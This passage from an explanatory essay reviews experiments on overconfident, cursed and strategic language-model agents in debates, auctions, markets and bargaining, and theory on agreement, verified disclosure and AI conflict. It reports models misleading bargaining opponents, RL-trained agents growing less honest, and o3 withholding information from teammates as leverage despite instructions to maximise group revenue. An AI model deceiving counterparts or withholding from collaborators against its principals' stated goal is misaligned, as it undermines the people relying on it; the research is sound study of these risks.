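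1. Let a be the share of debates in which the first side claims at least 75 percent, b the share in which the second side does, and q the share in which both do.
2. A calibrated side loses at most a quarter of the debates in which it makes this claim. Whenever both sides make it, one of them loses, so q is at most (a + b)/4.
3. At least one side makes the claim in a share a + b − q of the debates. This cannot exceed 1, so a + b is at most 1 + q.
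4. Therefore q is at most (1 + q)/4, which means that it is at most 1/3.

The models' 61.7 percent is almost twice that limit.

The researchers also ran three versions in which each model debated a copy of itself.

| Version | Average confidence after the opening | Average confidence at the end | Debates in which both sides were above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
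| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with each side's bets visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Telling the models the odds brought their average opening confidence down to 50 percent, but not every model followed the instruction. OpenAI's o3-mini always bet exactly 50, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 57 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36. The overall average then rose to 55.8 percent after the rebuttals and 57.1 percent at the end, though the last increase could be due to chance. Both copies had read almost the same speeches, which could not have improved both sides' chances.

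The version with visible bets also gives evidence on whether models learn from each other. When Aumann's two coin-tossers shared their estimates, they moved to the same figure. In the visible-bet version, each model could see how confident its opponent was, yet average confidence rose by 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 points when the bets were private. A model might reasonably dismiss a public bet as a bluff, which would explain why its confidence didn't fall but not why it rose.

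People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 percent on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8.

All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The larger models and the reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were no better calibrated than the others. This is some reason to doubt that greater capability fixes poor calibration, but ten models from one period are not enough evidence to be sure.

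A more serious difficulty is that the models were assigned sides, so a model told to argue for a motion may have reported an advocate's confidence rather than its best forecast. Prasad and Nguyen found that the models' private reasoning sometimes did not match the numbers they gave. The models also could not decline a debate, so we do not know whether a model that reported a 73 percent chance of winning would have paid to take part.

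The study therefore tests overconfidence, which is only one route to a bad contest and not the one that the naive dice player takes.

### Simulated crises

Prasad and Nguyen see a similar danger in military and diplomatic decisions. Citing a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, they write that overconfident models may keep acting aggressively because they believe their chances of victory outweigh their losses.

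*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places newer models in simulated nuclear crises and observes their choices. Earlier researchers mostly had to theorise about how such systems would behave or survey people about them. One argued that fast and opaque machine decisions could undermine the signalling that keeps a crisis stable. Others found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave humans with less control.

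Escalation in a simulation does not by itself show mutual optimism. A language model may escalate because it overestimates its forces or predicts that the other side will back down. It may also accept some risk of war for better terms, like the proposer in Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model, who makes no mistake. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to give the two sides different information and record each side's forecast of what the other will do. The experimenter could then check whether those forecasts were wrong, and whether they changed when the opponent refused to back down.

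### Bidding for an object of uncertain value

Auctions give better evidence on the second error, since bidders who ignore what winning reveals about their rivals' estimates suffer the winner's curse.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran such auctions with language models as the bidders in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026). In their common-value design, the object is worth a random amount between 20 and 29. Each bidder receives an estimate that may be off by up to 20 in either direction and is told to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, and second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

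| Bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made a profit | Second-price: winner's average profit | Second-price: winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

GPT-4o's losses grew with the number of rivals, as people's do. With seven bidders in a first-price auction, no winner made a profit.

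The size of the losses points to a second mistake. A fully cursed bidder ignores what winning reveals but interprets her own estimate correctly. If her estimate is anywhere from 9 to 40, she learns nothing from it, because an error of up to 20 could have produced it from any value between 20 and 29. She would treat the object as worth 24.5, the midpoint of those values, and bid no more than that. The object is always worth at least 20, so she could lose at most 4.5. If her estimate is below 9 or above 40, her largest possible loss is smaller.

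GPT-4o lost more than 4.5 on average in first-price auctions with six or seven bidders. If those auctions used the same range of values and the same errors, cursedness alone cannot explain the losses, and the model must also have misjudged its own evidence by relying too heavily on its estimate. The results therefore do not cleanly measure how far GPT-4o ignores what other bidders know.

Shah and colleagues also tested five models in auctions with three bidders. In some of these, each bidder knew what the object was worth to it, so it had nothing to learn from its rivals. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, then bid almost exactly the theoretical amount, deviating by an average of 0.1 percent in first-price auctions and 0.2 percent in second-price ones. In common-value auctions, its average deviations were 30.2 and 14.8 percent, respectively.

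Shah and colleagues use winners' profits to measure deviations in common-value auctions, so the two sets of percentages are not on the same scale. The measure also counts deviations in either direction, and GPT-5-mini played only 30 auctions of each common-value kind. Still, GPT-5-mini can work out the right bid when its value is certain and goes wrong when its value depends on what others know, so it is not simply bad at auctions. It did better than GPT-4o, whose deviations in the same common-value auctions were 60.0 and 40.6 percent.

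The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o improved with experience by having it play 15 sealed-bid auctions in a row. Its prompt listed its past values, bids and profits, along with everyone else's past bids. In first-price auctions, its average deviation was 25.2 percent in both the first five rounds and the last five. It did not improve in second-price auctions either. The dice players who kept a score for each number eventually stopped making losing bets, but a language model that has a record of its past results will not necessarily use it. Fifteen rounds is a short test, though, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

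### Buying from a seller who knows more

In markets for repairs, medical care or legal advice, the seller often knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. Sellers can provide a cheap treatment, which costs them 2 and solves only small problems, or an expensive one, which costs them 6 and solves both kinds. A solution is worth 10 to the buyer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment before they learn anything about the buyers' problems.

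In the basic version, a seller can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The cheap treatment works half the time, so a buyer who expects this values a purchase at 5 minus the price of the expensive treatment. Sellers prompted to maximise their own payoff charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. A purchase was therefore worth −2 to such a buyer, and no buyer made a purchase in single-round markets.

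That was the right decision, but another version suggests that the buyers may not have reached it by thinking about the sellers' incentives. In that version, a seller must charge the price of the treatment it provides, so it earns more by providing the one with the larger profit margin. Buyers can work out the margins from the posted prices.

| Sellers' instructions | Average prices | Profit on the cheap treatment | Profit on the expensive treatment | Buyer's expected payoff if sellers follow their incentives | Buyers who bought |
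|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated aim | 4 and 7 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | all |
| Maximise own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | none |

In the first row, sellers earn more from the cheap treatment, so buyers should expect to receive it every time. Buying therefore gives them 5 − 4 = 1 on average, less than the 1.6 for staying out, yet all of them bought. In the second row, sellers gain nothing by cheating. Honest treatment would have been worth 10 − 7 = 3 to buyers on average, but nobody bought. The buyers seem to have responded to the prices and ignored the sellers' margins.

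In the second row, staying out happened to do the buyers no harm, because many of those sellers intended to cheat even though cheating would not have earned them more.

The buyers mispredicted the seller's next action, so they are closer to a level-k player with a poor model of the opponent. Their mistake looks like cursedness, but sellers set prices before making a diagnosis, so the prices could not contain any information about a buyer's problem.

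Erlei and Meub then ran the basic market for 16 rounds. Competition brought prices down, and from the fourth round on, almost every buyer bought. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff kept charging the higher price for the cheap treatment. With these sellers, the four buyers together earned 55 over the whole game when they could recognise individual sellers from round to round, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out. They earned 160 when they could not recognise sellers. When sellers had no stated aim, recognition instead helped buyers, who earned 184 with it and 103 without it.

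The buyers who earned only 55 could see their own past payoffs, but these were hard to learn from. Each purchase brought either 10 or nothing, before subtracting the price, depending on whether the problem was small. The standard deviation of a single purchase was therefore about 5, and the standard error of the average over 16 purchases was about 1.25. These buyers fell short of the outside option by only about 0.7 per round, so they could not reliably have learned from their payoffs alone that they should leave, though they could have worked it out from the sellers' incentives.

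Two changes made a large difference even in a single round. When sellers had to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer entered the market. When sellers were prompted to maximise the total payoff of both sides, they almost stopped cheating, but set prices so low that they lost money.

None of these results is an example of mutual optimism, because one side misjudged the deal and the other profited from it. The buyers who did worst lost 47 compared with staying out, while the sellers earned 100, so the eight agents together still gained from trading.

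### Bargaining with a secret limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied language models that bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. For a kilogram of rice, the maximum is between $2.10 and $3.00 and the minimum between $1.20 and $2.10. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and a price offer. As soon as the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, both get nothing.

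The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit or only its range. They ran 320 negotiations for each of five models, and almost all ended in a deal. Theory predicts that an agent who knows both limits will take most of the gain from a trade with one who does not, but the opposite happened with every model.

| Model | Buyer's share of the gain when only the seller knows both limits | Seller's share of the gain when only the buyer knows both limits |
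|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious demand and the informed agent made concessions towards it. The informed agents usually misled their opponents about their own limits, but gained little by doing so. So knowing more than the other side did not make these models dangerous opponents, at least without further training.

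This changed when the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with its own profit as the reward. A trained buyer facing an untrained seller pushed the price down by about 45 percent of the available gain. A trained seller pushed it up by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's own limit. The buyer lost money on deals it could have recognised as bad without knowing anything about the seller. The agents also became less honest in the role they were trained for.

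The researchers then trained a single model to play both roles against itself. It closed fewer deals than the untrained model. When one side knew more than the other, the two sides' combined profit fell by up to 14 percent of the available gain. Each side had learned to demand more, and when both demand too much, neither gets anything.

This joint loss is a missed opportunity, like the sound used car that goes unsold. In these negotiations the buyer's limit is always at least as high as the seller's, so every deal creates a gain to share and no deal can harm both sides. The study shows that training for individual profit can reduce what two agents earn together, but it cannot test whether such training would lead them into a contest that neither should enter.

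### Two markets with opposite results

Models do not always trade badly. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested them in an experiment that regularly produces price bubbles among human traders. Traders start with cash and shares and can trade for 30 periods. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. At the end, each share pays out 14. The average dividend of 0.70 is 5 percent of 14, the same return as cash, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

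Twenty copies of the same model traded with each other, and the researchers compared the prices with those from 19 markets of human traders. They report the mean squared distance of the price from 14, and the square root of that figure gives the typical distance.

| Traders | Mean squared distance from 14 | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 |
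| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 |
| People (average price) | 429.80 | 20.7 |

Even the worst model stayed much closer to the true value than people did. Most of the models also predicted the next period's price well, with an average error of 0.04 for GPT-4o and 1.54 for people. When four copies of each model traded in one mixed market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs. The third run produced a noticeable bubble, though smaller than those people typically create.

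This is evidence against the idea that models are always too optimistic about a purchase. But these traders all had the same information about the share. Each could calculate the share's value with a single division, and a trader who had done so had nothing to learn from another's offer. The experiment therefore shows that some models can avoid a speculative frenzy when the facts are public, which the naive dice player could probably do too.

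*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) found worse results with newer models. It repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith on the *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers can both post offers at any time. Most stock exchanges use this system. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each have a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. If the market works perfectly, six trades happen at about $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds, although none knew the others' limits.

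The researchers measured how far prices spread around $2.00, as a percentage of that price, and how much of the possible gain the traders realised.

| Traders | Price spread in round 1 | Price spread in round 5 | Share of the possible gain in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported |

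Only GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest of the three models, improved steadily, and its prices still varied about three times as much as people's. GPT-5.4 made between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round on average instead of six. Its agents often changed an offer by one cent at a time and ran out of turns before reaching a price both sides would accept. A perfect round yields a total gain of $7.50, so a market that realises 67 percent of it has a joint loss of about $2.50.

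The two studies are consistent because Henning and colleagues' traders could calculate the right price, while Struski and colleagues' traders had to discover it through haggling. Struski and colleagues' traders failed by trading too little. Each trader's limit applied only to that trader, so an eager buyer revealed nothing about what the good was worth to anyone else. A trader that ignored what others' offers revealed about their limits might have haggled badly, but would not have bought something worth less than it thought.

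### What a direct test would need

An experiment directly tests mutual optimism only if each agent has private information that affects the other's payoff, each is free to refuse, and going ahead leaves the two worse off in total than refusing would. Each of the studies above lacks at least one of these features.

| Experiment | Private information that matters to the other side | Freedom to refuse | Can going ahead cause a joint loss? |
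|---|---|---|---|
| Debates (Prasad and Nguyen) | very little | no | no, one side wins what the other loses |
| Common-value auctions (Shah and colleagues) | yes | yes, by bidding low | no, the auctioneer gains what the winner loses |
| Hidden quality (Erlei and Meub) | yes, but only sellers have it | yes | not on average |
| Bargaining (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | no, each limit affects only its owner's payoff | yes | no, only a missed deal can |
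| Asset market (Henning and colleagues) | no | yes | no, trades only move money and shares |
| Double auction (Struski and colleagues) | no, each limit affects only its owner's payoff | yes | only if a trader accepts a price beyond its own limit |

The common-value auctions come closest to harmful mutual optimism. Several bidders each have a reason to expect a profit, but together they end up with less than if they had all stayed out. However, the auctioneer receives what they lose, so an auction is more like an ordinary transfer than a war or a bet with a fee.

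A brief search found no published experiment in which language models bet against each other on private signals. The highest-die game would be a simple way to run one. An experimenter could deal each model a number and let it join or decline under two conditions, one where the opponent has to join and one where the opponent can decline. Nothing else changes, so any difference in the model's choices must come from how it treats the opponent's freedom to decline.

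With a 4, joining is worthwhile when the opponent has no choice, but not when the opponent must also consent. A model that joins with a 4 in both conditions behaves like the naive player. If it joins with a 4 only when the opponent has no choice, it has allowed for what the opponent's consent implies about the opponent's number. If it also joins with a 3 when the opponent has no choice, it is overconfident, since a 3 loses more often than it wins against a random number. One experiment could therefore separate overconfidence from the failure to account for the opponent's consent, which the debates and auctions do not distinguish.

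The experimenter should charge a small fee for each rejected offer, as Søvik did with people. The no-trade argument may be in the model's training data, in which case the model could repeat the conclusion without being able to apply it. Changing the story and the payoffs would help to detect this, as would using Milgrom and Stokey's bet with five signals, which a model could not learn to refuse by reasoning only one step ahead.

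## Which arrangements reduce the danger

Alice and Bob would not compete if they could see each other's dice, so an obvious remedy is for agents to share what they know. Often they cannot share everything. A forecasting system may have learned from millions of records, and a doctor may find it hard to put an impression of a patient into words. But they can exchange estimates, and each can revise its own in response.

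### Taking turns to announce estimates

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two people who share a prior and take turns stating and revising their probability for some event. If there are only finitely many pieces of information each could have received, they always end up with the same probability. They may seem stuck before then, because for any number n, there is a case in which both repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps before they agree.

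Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that such conversations need not be long. If two honest agents share a prior, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows.

1. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob combines it with his own information, so his new estimate reflects everything that hers told him and more.
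2. Better-informed estimates lie closer to 0 and 1, so their squares are higher on average. The increase equals the average squared difference between Bob's new estimate and Alice's.
3. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε².
4. The average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

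If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 4,000 messages. An ε of 0.05 is small enough to rule out an even-money bet with a fee of 0.05. Many cases need far fewer messages, and in the dice game one honest estimate is enough.

The estimate they agree on may be poor. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50 percent and agree at once, although their combined information would tell them for certain whether the coins match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis consider such cases rare, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is approximately right. But agreeing on a poor estimate can still prevent a bad bet, because two agents who both say 50 percent will not pay a fee to bet against each other at even odds.

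In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice answers with 90 percent. If both are honest and share a prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average, which is rarely how real arguments go.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

Aaronson's agents must update a probability distribution over every possible state of the world. He also gives a version for agents with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε is 0.05, 1/ε⁶ alone is 64 million. He concedes that the procedure is not practical.

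*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires less of the agents. In its main example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new patient each day. They take turns giving estimates until the two are close enough, and then both learn the outcome. The model must satisfy *conversation calibration*. For example, on the days when the doctor has just said 30 percent and the model replies 60 percent, the predicted event must happen 60 percent of the time. The model's reply must match the event's frequency for every other pair of estimates too. The doctor must meet the same condition. Neither has to use the rest of the conversation correctly, as a perfect Bayesian would.

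A naive dice player would fail this test because she values a 4 the same whether or not Bob has said he wants to play. Conversation calibration requires her to take his answer into account, but not to understand why he gave it.

If both sides meet the condition, they agree within ε on a fraction 1 − δ of days after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's limit, for a similar reason. A calibrated reply that differs from the estimate it answers has a lower average squared error, and that error cannot fall below zero. Longer conversations therefore improve accuracy more. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for converting any existing model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever its partner is.

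The doctor may prefer to recommend a treatment instead of giving a number. In that case, they stop when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best one, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. The limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, or 200 when ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that agents who announce their preferred actions until they agree can exchange arbitrarily many bits on problems that another method would solve with few. The value of their final choice can also shrink exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

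### Why opponents exaggerate

The doctor and the model share the goal of finding the right answer, but Alice and Bob each want to win. If Alice has a 5 and honestly says that her chance of winning is 4 in 6, Bob can work out her number. But if he believed whatever she said, she could do better by lying.

The lie that helps Alice depends on the rules. Under the mutual-consent rule, if Alice has a 6, she wants Bob to join, so she would claim to have a 2. Under the either-side rule, if she has a 2, she wants him to hold back, so she would claim to have a 6. If Bob had a 5 and believed her, he would hold back, and she would save 1.05. Since Bob can expect this lie, he should ignore her claim, and they compete as often as before.

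A government that appears stronger can expect better terms, so its opponent has reason to doubt what it says about its strength. Fearon considered this a central reason why governments cannot simply share what they know about their strength.

Conversation calibration gives a listener some protection. If Bob repeatedly claims a 90 percent chance of winning but wins half the time, a calibrated model will learn to discount the claim. But it still won't learn what Bob knows, and the agreement guarantee no longer applies because Bob is not calibrated. The model also needs to learn who would have won the contests it avoided. In a dice game, an umpire can provide this information by revealing the dice after a peaceful round, but it isn't available for a war that never took place.

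### Showing instead of telling

Alice cannot lie about her die if she has to show it. She may also show it without being forced. Suppose Bob has agreed to pay her one dollar for each spot on the die if she shows it, and the average for players who hide theirs if she doesn't.

If everyone hid their dice, Bob would pay $3.50, so players with a 4, 5 or 6 would rather show them. Only players with a 1, 2 or 3 would then keep hiding, and Bob would pay $2, so a player with a 3 would show it too. For the remaining players, with a 1 or 2, he would pay $1.50, so those with a 2 would also show theirs. Bob can therefore treat anyone who stays silent as having a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

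In the highest-die game, verified disclosure can prevent a contest even under the either-side rule. Suppose the players agree that an umpire will turn over both dice before anyone can start a contest. The player with the higher number would gain 0.95 from a contest, and the other would lose 1.05. Both are better off if the player with the lower number pays the other between 0.95 and 1.05 to avoid it.

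A payment of 1 splits the saving equally. The winner receives 1 instead of 0.95, and the loser gives up 1 instead of 1.05. If the dice are equal, no payment is needed, because each player would lose 0.05 in a contest and so prefers to hold back. The joint loss falls from about 9.7 points per hundred rounds to zero. If the fee is c, the payment must be between 1 − c and 1 + c.

Players would accept this arrangement even after seeing their own numbers. A player with any number from 2 to 6 gains 0.05 on average compared with the equilibrium in which each player chooses the contest on a 2 or more. A player with a 1 gains about 0.04, because in five rounds out of six she pays 1 instead of losing 1.05.

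Bob's payment must depend on there being no contest. If he paid in advance, Alice could keep the money and still gain 0.95 by starting a contest. If she had to give up her chance to compete before he paid, he would have no reason to pay. The umpire can solve this by holding the money until the round is over. The arrangement therefore needs a way to enforce the deal as well as proof of the numbers.

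### When proof of strength reveals a weakness

Unravelling can fail if disclosure takes substantial resources, or if others cannot tell whether a silent agent was able to disclose anything. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds a case, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model, in which the same inspection reveals both an agent's strength and a weak point.

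Suppose a country's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. Its opponent would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will not attack without more information. Inspectors who came to assess the country's army would also discover the weak point.

With the earlier bargaining numbers, a strong responder gets 0.7 from war. If it proves its strength, the proposer offers exactly 0.7, so the responder gains nothing. It will therefore refuse inspection if exposing the weak point does it any harm. The proposer then offers 0.3, the responder rejects the offer, and they fight.

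DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each agent submits a program that determines what it reveals and what it does, and both can depend on the other agents' programs. The responder's program could allow an inspection only if the proposer's program will leave the weak point alone and offer 0.8. The responder then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the proposer gets 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from war.

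They prove that agents can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, without a mediator, under these conditions:

- The agents share a prior over one another's private information.
- Each can prove exactly what it knows, or reveal nothing.
- Each can commit to a program that responds to the other programs.
- All can see a random signal that they trust, such as a public coin toss.
- The outcome gives every type at least as much as it could get if the others shared their information, kept it in the dark and punished it.

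In the dice game, Alice's program could show her die and accept the payment of 1 if Bob's program would do the same, and otherwise hide her die and start the contest.

The simplest such programs cooperate only with exact copies of particular programs, so a harmless difference in the code would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that runs the others to see what they would do. Two of these programs would normally run each other forever, so each has a small chance ε of disclosing and cooperating without completing its checks.

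An opponent can exploit this small chance to gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff when ε is 1 percent. A smaller ε lowers this limit, but the programs run each other for longer before they stop.

A more basic problem is proving that an agent is running the code it has shown. A rival could show a harmless program and run another. The code may also contain the secrets the agent wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system that reports only what both programs allow. They acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment their result requires. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how similar obstacles arise between people and AI systems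 because the systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret.

### Why capable agents may still not disclose

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks whether much more capable systems would overcome these obstacles. He calls a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for everyone involved. He attributes costly conflict among rational agents mainly to private information that they cannot or will not disclose, inability to commit to a peaceful deal, and miscoordination. Mutual optimism in Slantchev and Tarar's sense belongs under private information. Cursed players fall outside this classification because they misjudge their own payoffs.

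Clifton gives several reasons why capable agents might keep information private. An agent that takes time to design a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals. Some systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. Very complex agents may be impossible to summarise, so resource-intensive simulations may be the only way to find out how willing they are to fight.

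These reasons concern whether disclosure is practical. An agent may also refuse unconditional disclosure because it would expose a weakness. But Clifton argues that an efficient equilibrium always exists if conditional disclosure is possible, so if agents don't use conditional disclosure, it must not have been feasible.

Agents may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. If every other program ignores what it learns and reveals nothing, an agent gains nothing by offering conditional disclosure, so universal secrecy can also be an equilibrium.

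Agents may also want different deals. In the dice game, any payment from 0.95 to 1.05 is better for both players than a contest. If Alice's program is set to accept no less than 1.04 and Bob's to pay no more than 0.96, they compete even though each has seen the other's die. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* likewise describes disclosure and commitment as helpful but insufficient, because agents can still miscoordinate.

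Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that systems from different developers are especially likely to have incompatible priors or ideas of a fair bargain. It recommends that developers coordinate before release, for instance on training environments and rewards. Clifton notes that a greater ability to make commitments might encourage agents to make more threats, so it could make matters worse before it contributes to a solution.

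#### Models that withhold for no reward

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents share information when they lose nothing by doing so. It used groups of ten copies of the same language model. Each copy had different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete its tasks. A public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

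Other versions of the experiment automated part of the work. With automatic requests, agents mainly had to decide whether to share. With automatic sending, they only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. The table gives results for five of the eight models as a percentage of what perfect play achieved.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
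| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the tasks, since it reached 95 percent when the system sent the information for it, but it did badly when it had to share the information itself. In 39 percent of its private reasoning notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the environment contained nothing to bargain for.

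The evidence on o3-mini is less clear. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that withhold, but in normal play it answered about 95 percent of requests. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent only when the system made requests automatically, so the drop may have come from difficulty handling so many requests.

When senders received a small bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece of information they shared, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks, which was about half of what perfect play achieved. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 75 percent with the bonus and doubled when the researchers instead gave explicit instructions.

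All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and eight is too few to show how cooperation varies with capability. The experiment also did not include a harmful contest that agents could enter. But developers who rely on agents to volunteer what they know should test whether they do, even when the agents have no reason to refuse.

### A right to decline and a cap on stakes

Other arrangements don't change what anyone knows. Giving each agent the right to decline replaces the either-side rule with the mutual-consent rule. In the dice game, this ends contests between perfect reasoners and cuts those between naive players by two thirds. It also makes declining safe, and the limit on contests between no-regret learners holds only if declining is safe.

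The right to refuse a joint action protects agents only as far as it can be enforced. A market operator can refuse to execute a trade until both sides confirm it, but nobody can reliably enforce a government's right to decline an invasion. A veto can also block joint actions that would benefit everyone, because one mistaken refusal is enough to stop them.

A cap on stakes works even if agents draw no inferences from each other's choices. Suppose the winner of the dice game receives s from the loser instead of 1, while each player still pays a fee of 0.05. Under mutual consent, naive players behave as follows.

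| Stake | Naive players join on | Share of rounds with a contest | Joint loss over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.30 | 4, 5 or 6 | 9/36 | 2.50 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 5 or 6 | 4/36 | 1.11 |
| 0.06 to 0.10 | 6 | 1/36 | 0.28 |
| below 0.06 | no number | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the stake from 1 to 0.5 doesn't help here, because a player with a 4 still expects to profit. A cap prevents every contest only if even a player with a 6 expects to win less than the fee. A cap also helps when agents have different priors. In the tennis bet, Alice and Bob were each 60 percent sure of a different player, so each would expect to win a fifth of the stake, and a cap below 0.25 would stop them.

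Under the either-side rule, a stake below 0.06 makes peace an equilibrium, but the one in which both players always choose the contest remains.

### What no procedure can guarantee

When agents cannot prove what they know, even a well-designed negotiation has limits. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known limit in 1983. In their setting, a seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them, and their possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. If both can walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure guarantees a trade whenever the buyer values the object more.

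For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, because allowing more trades would give the buyer and seller too much reason to misstate their values. This procedure achieves 84 percent of the possible gain.

The overlap matters because, in the rice negotiations between language models, the buyer's limit was always at least $2.10 and the seller's was never above that, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have produced a deal every time. The theorem is also about missed trades, not harmful contests.

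*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) extends this kind of analysis to war. It shows that if governments are uncertain about each other's strength and the losses from war are small enough, no bargaining procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace.

The earlier case of two governments, each equally likely to be strong or weak, shows why. A strong one still beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, but suppose war now lowers each side's payoff by 0.12.

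No procedure can guarantee peace in this example unless war costs each side at least 0.15, and here it costs 0.12. If a procedure always led to peace, a weak government could say whatever a strong one would say and receive the same share, so each government would expect the same share whether it was strong or weak. The two expected shares add up to 1, so at least one government would expect no more than half. But a strong government wins 65 percent of its wars on average, which makes war worth 0.65 − 0.12 = 0.53 to it. A government that expected no more than half would therefore rather fight when it was strong.

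Uncertainty about costs is less dangerous than uncertainty about strength. If both governments know that they are evenly matched, war is worth less than half the prize to each, whatever it privately expects the war to cost. Both therefore prefer an even split to war.

Both impossibility results depend on weak agents being able to imitate strong ones. Verified disclosure prevents this, so the payment in the dice game and DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can achieve more than these theorems allow.

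### A mediator who keeps secrets

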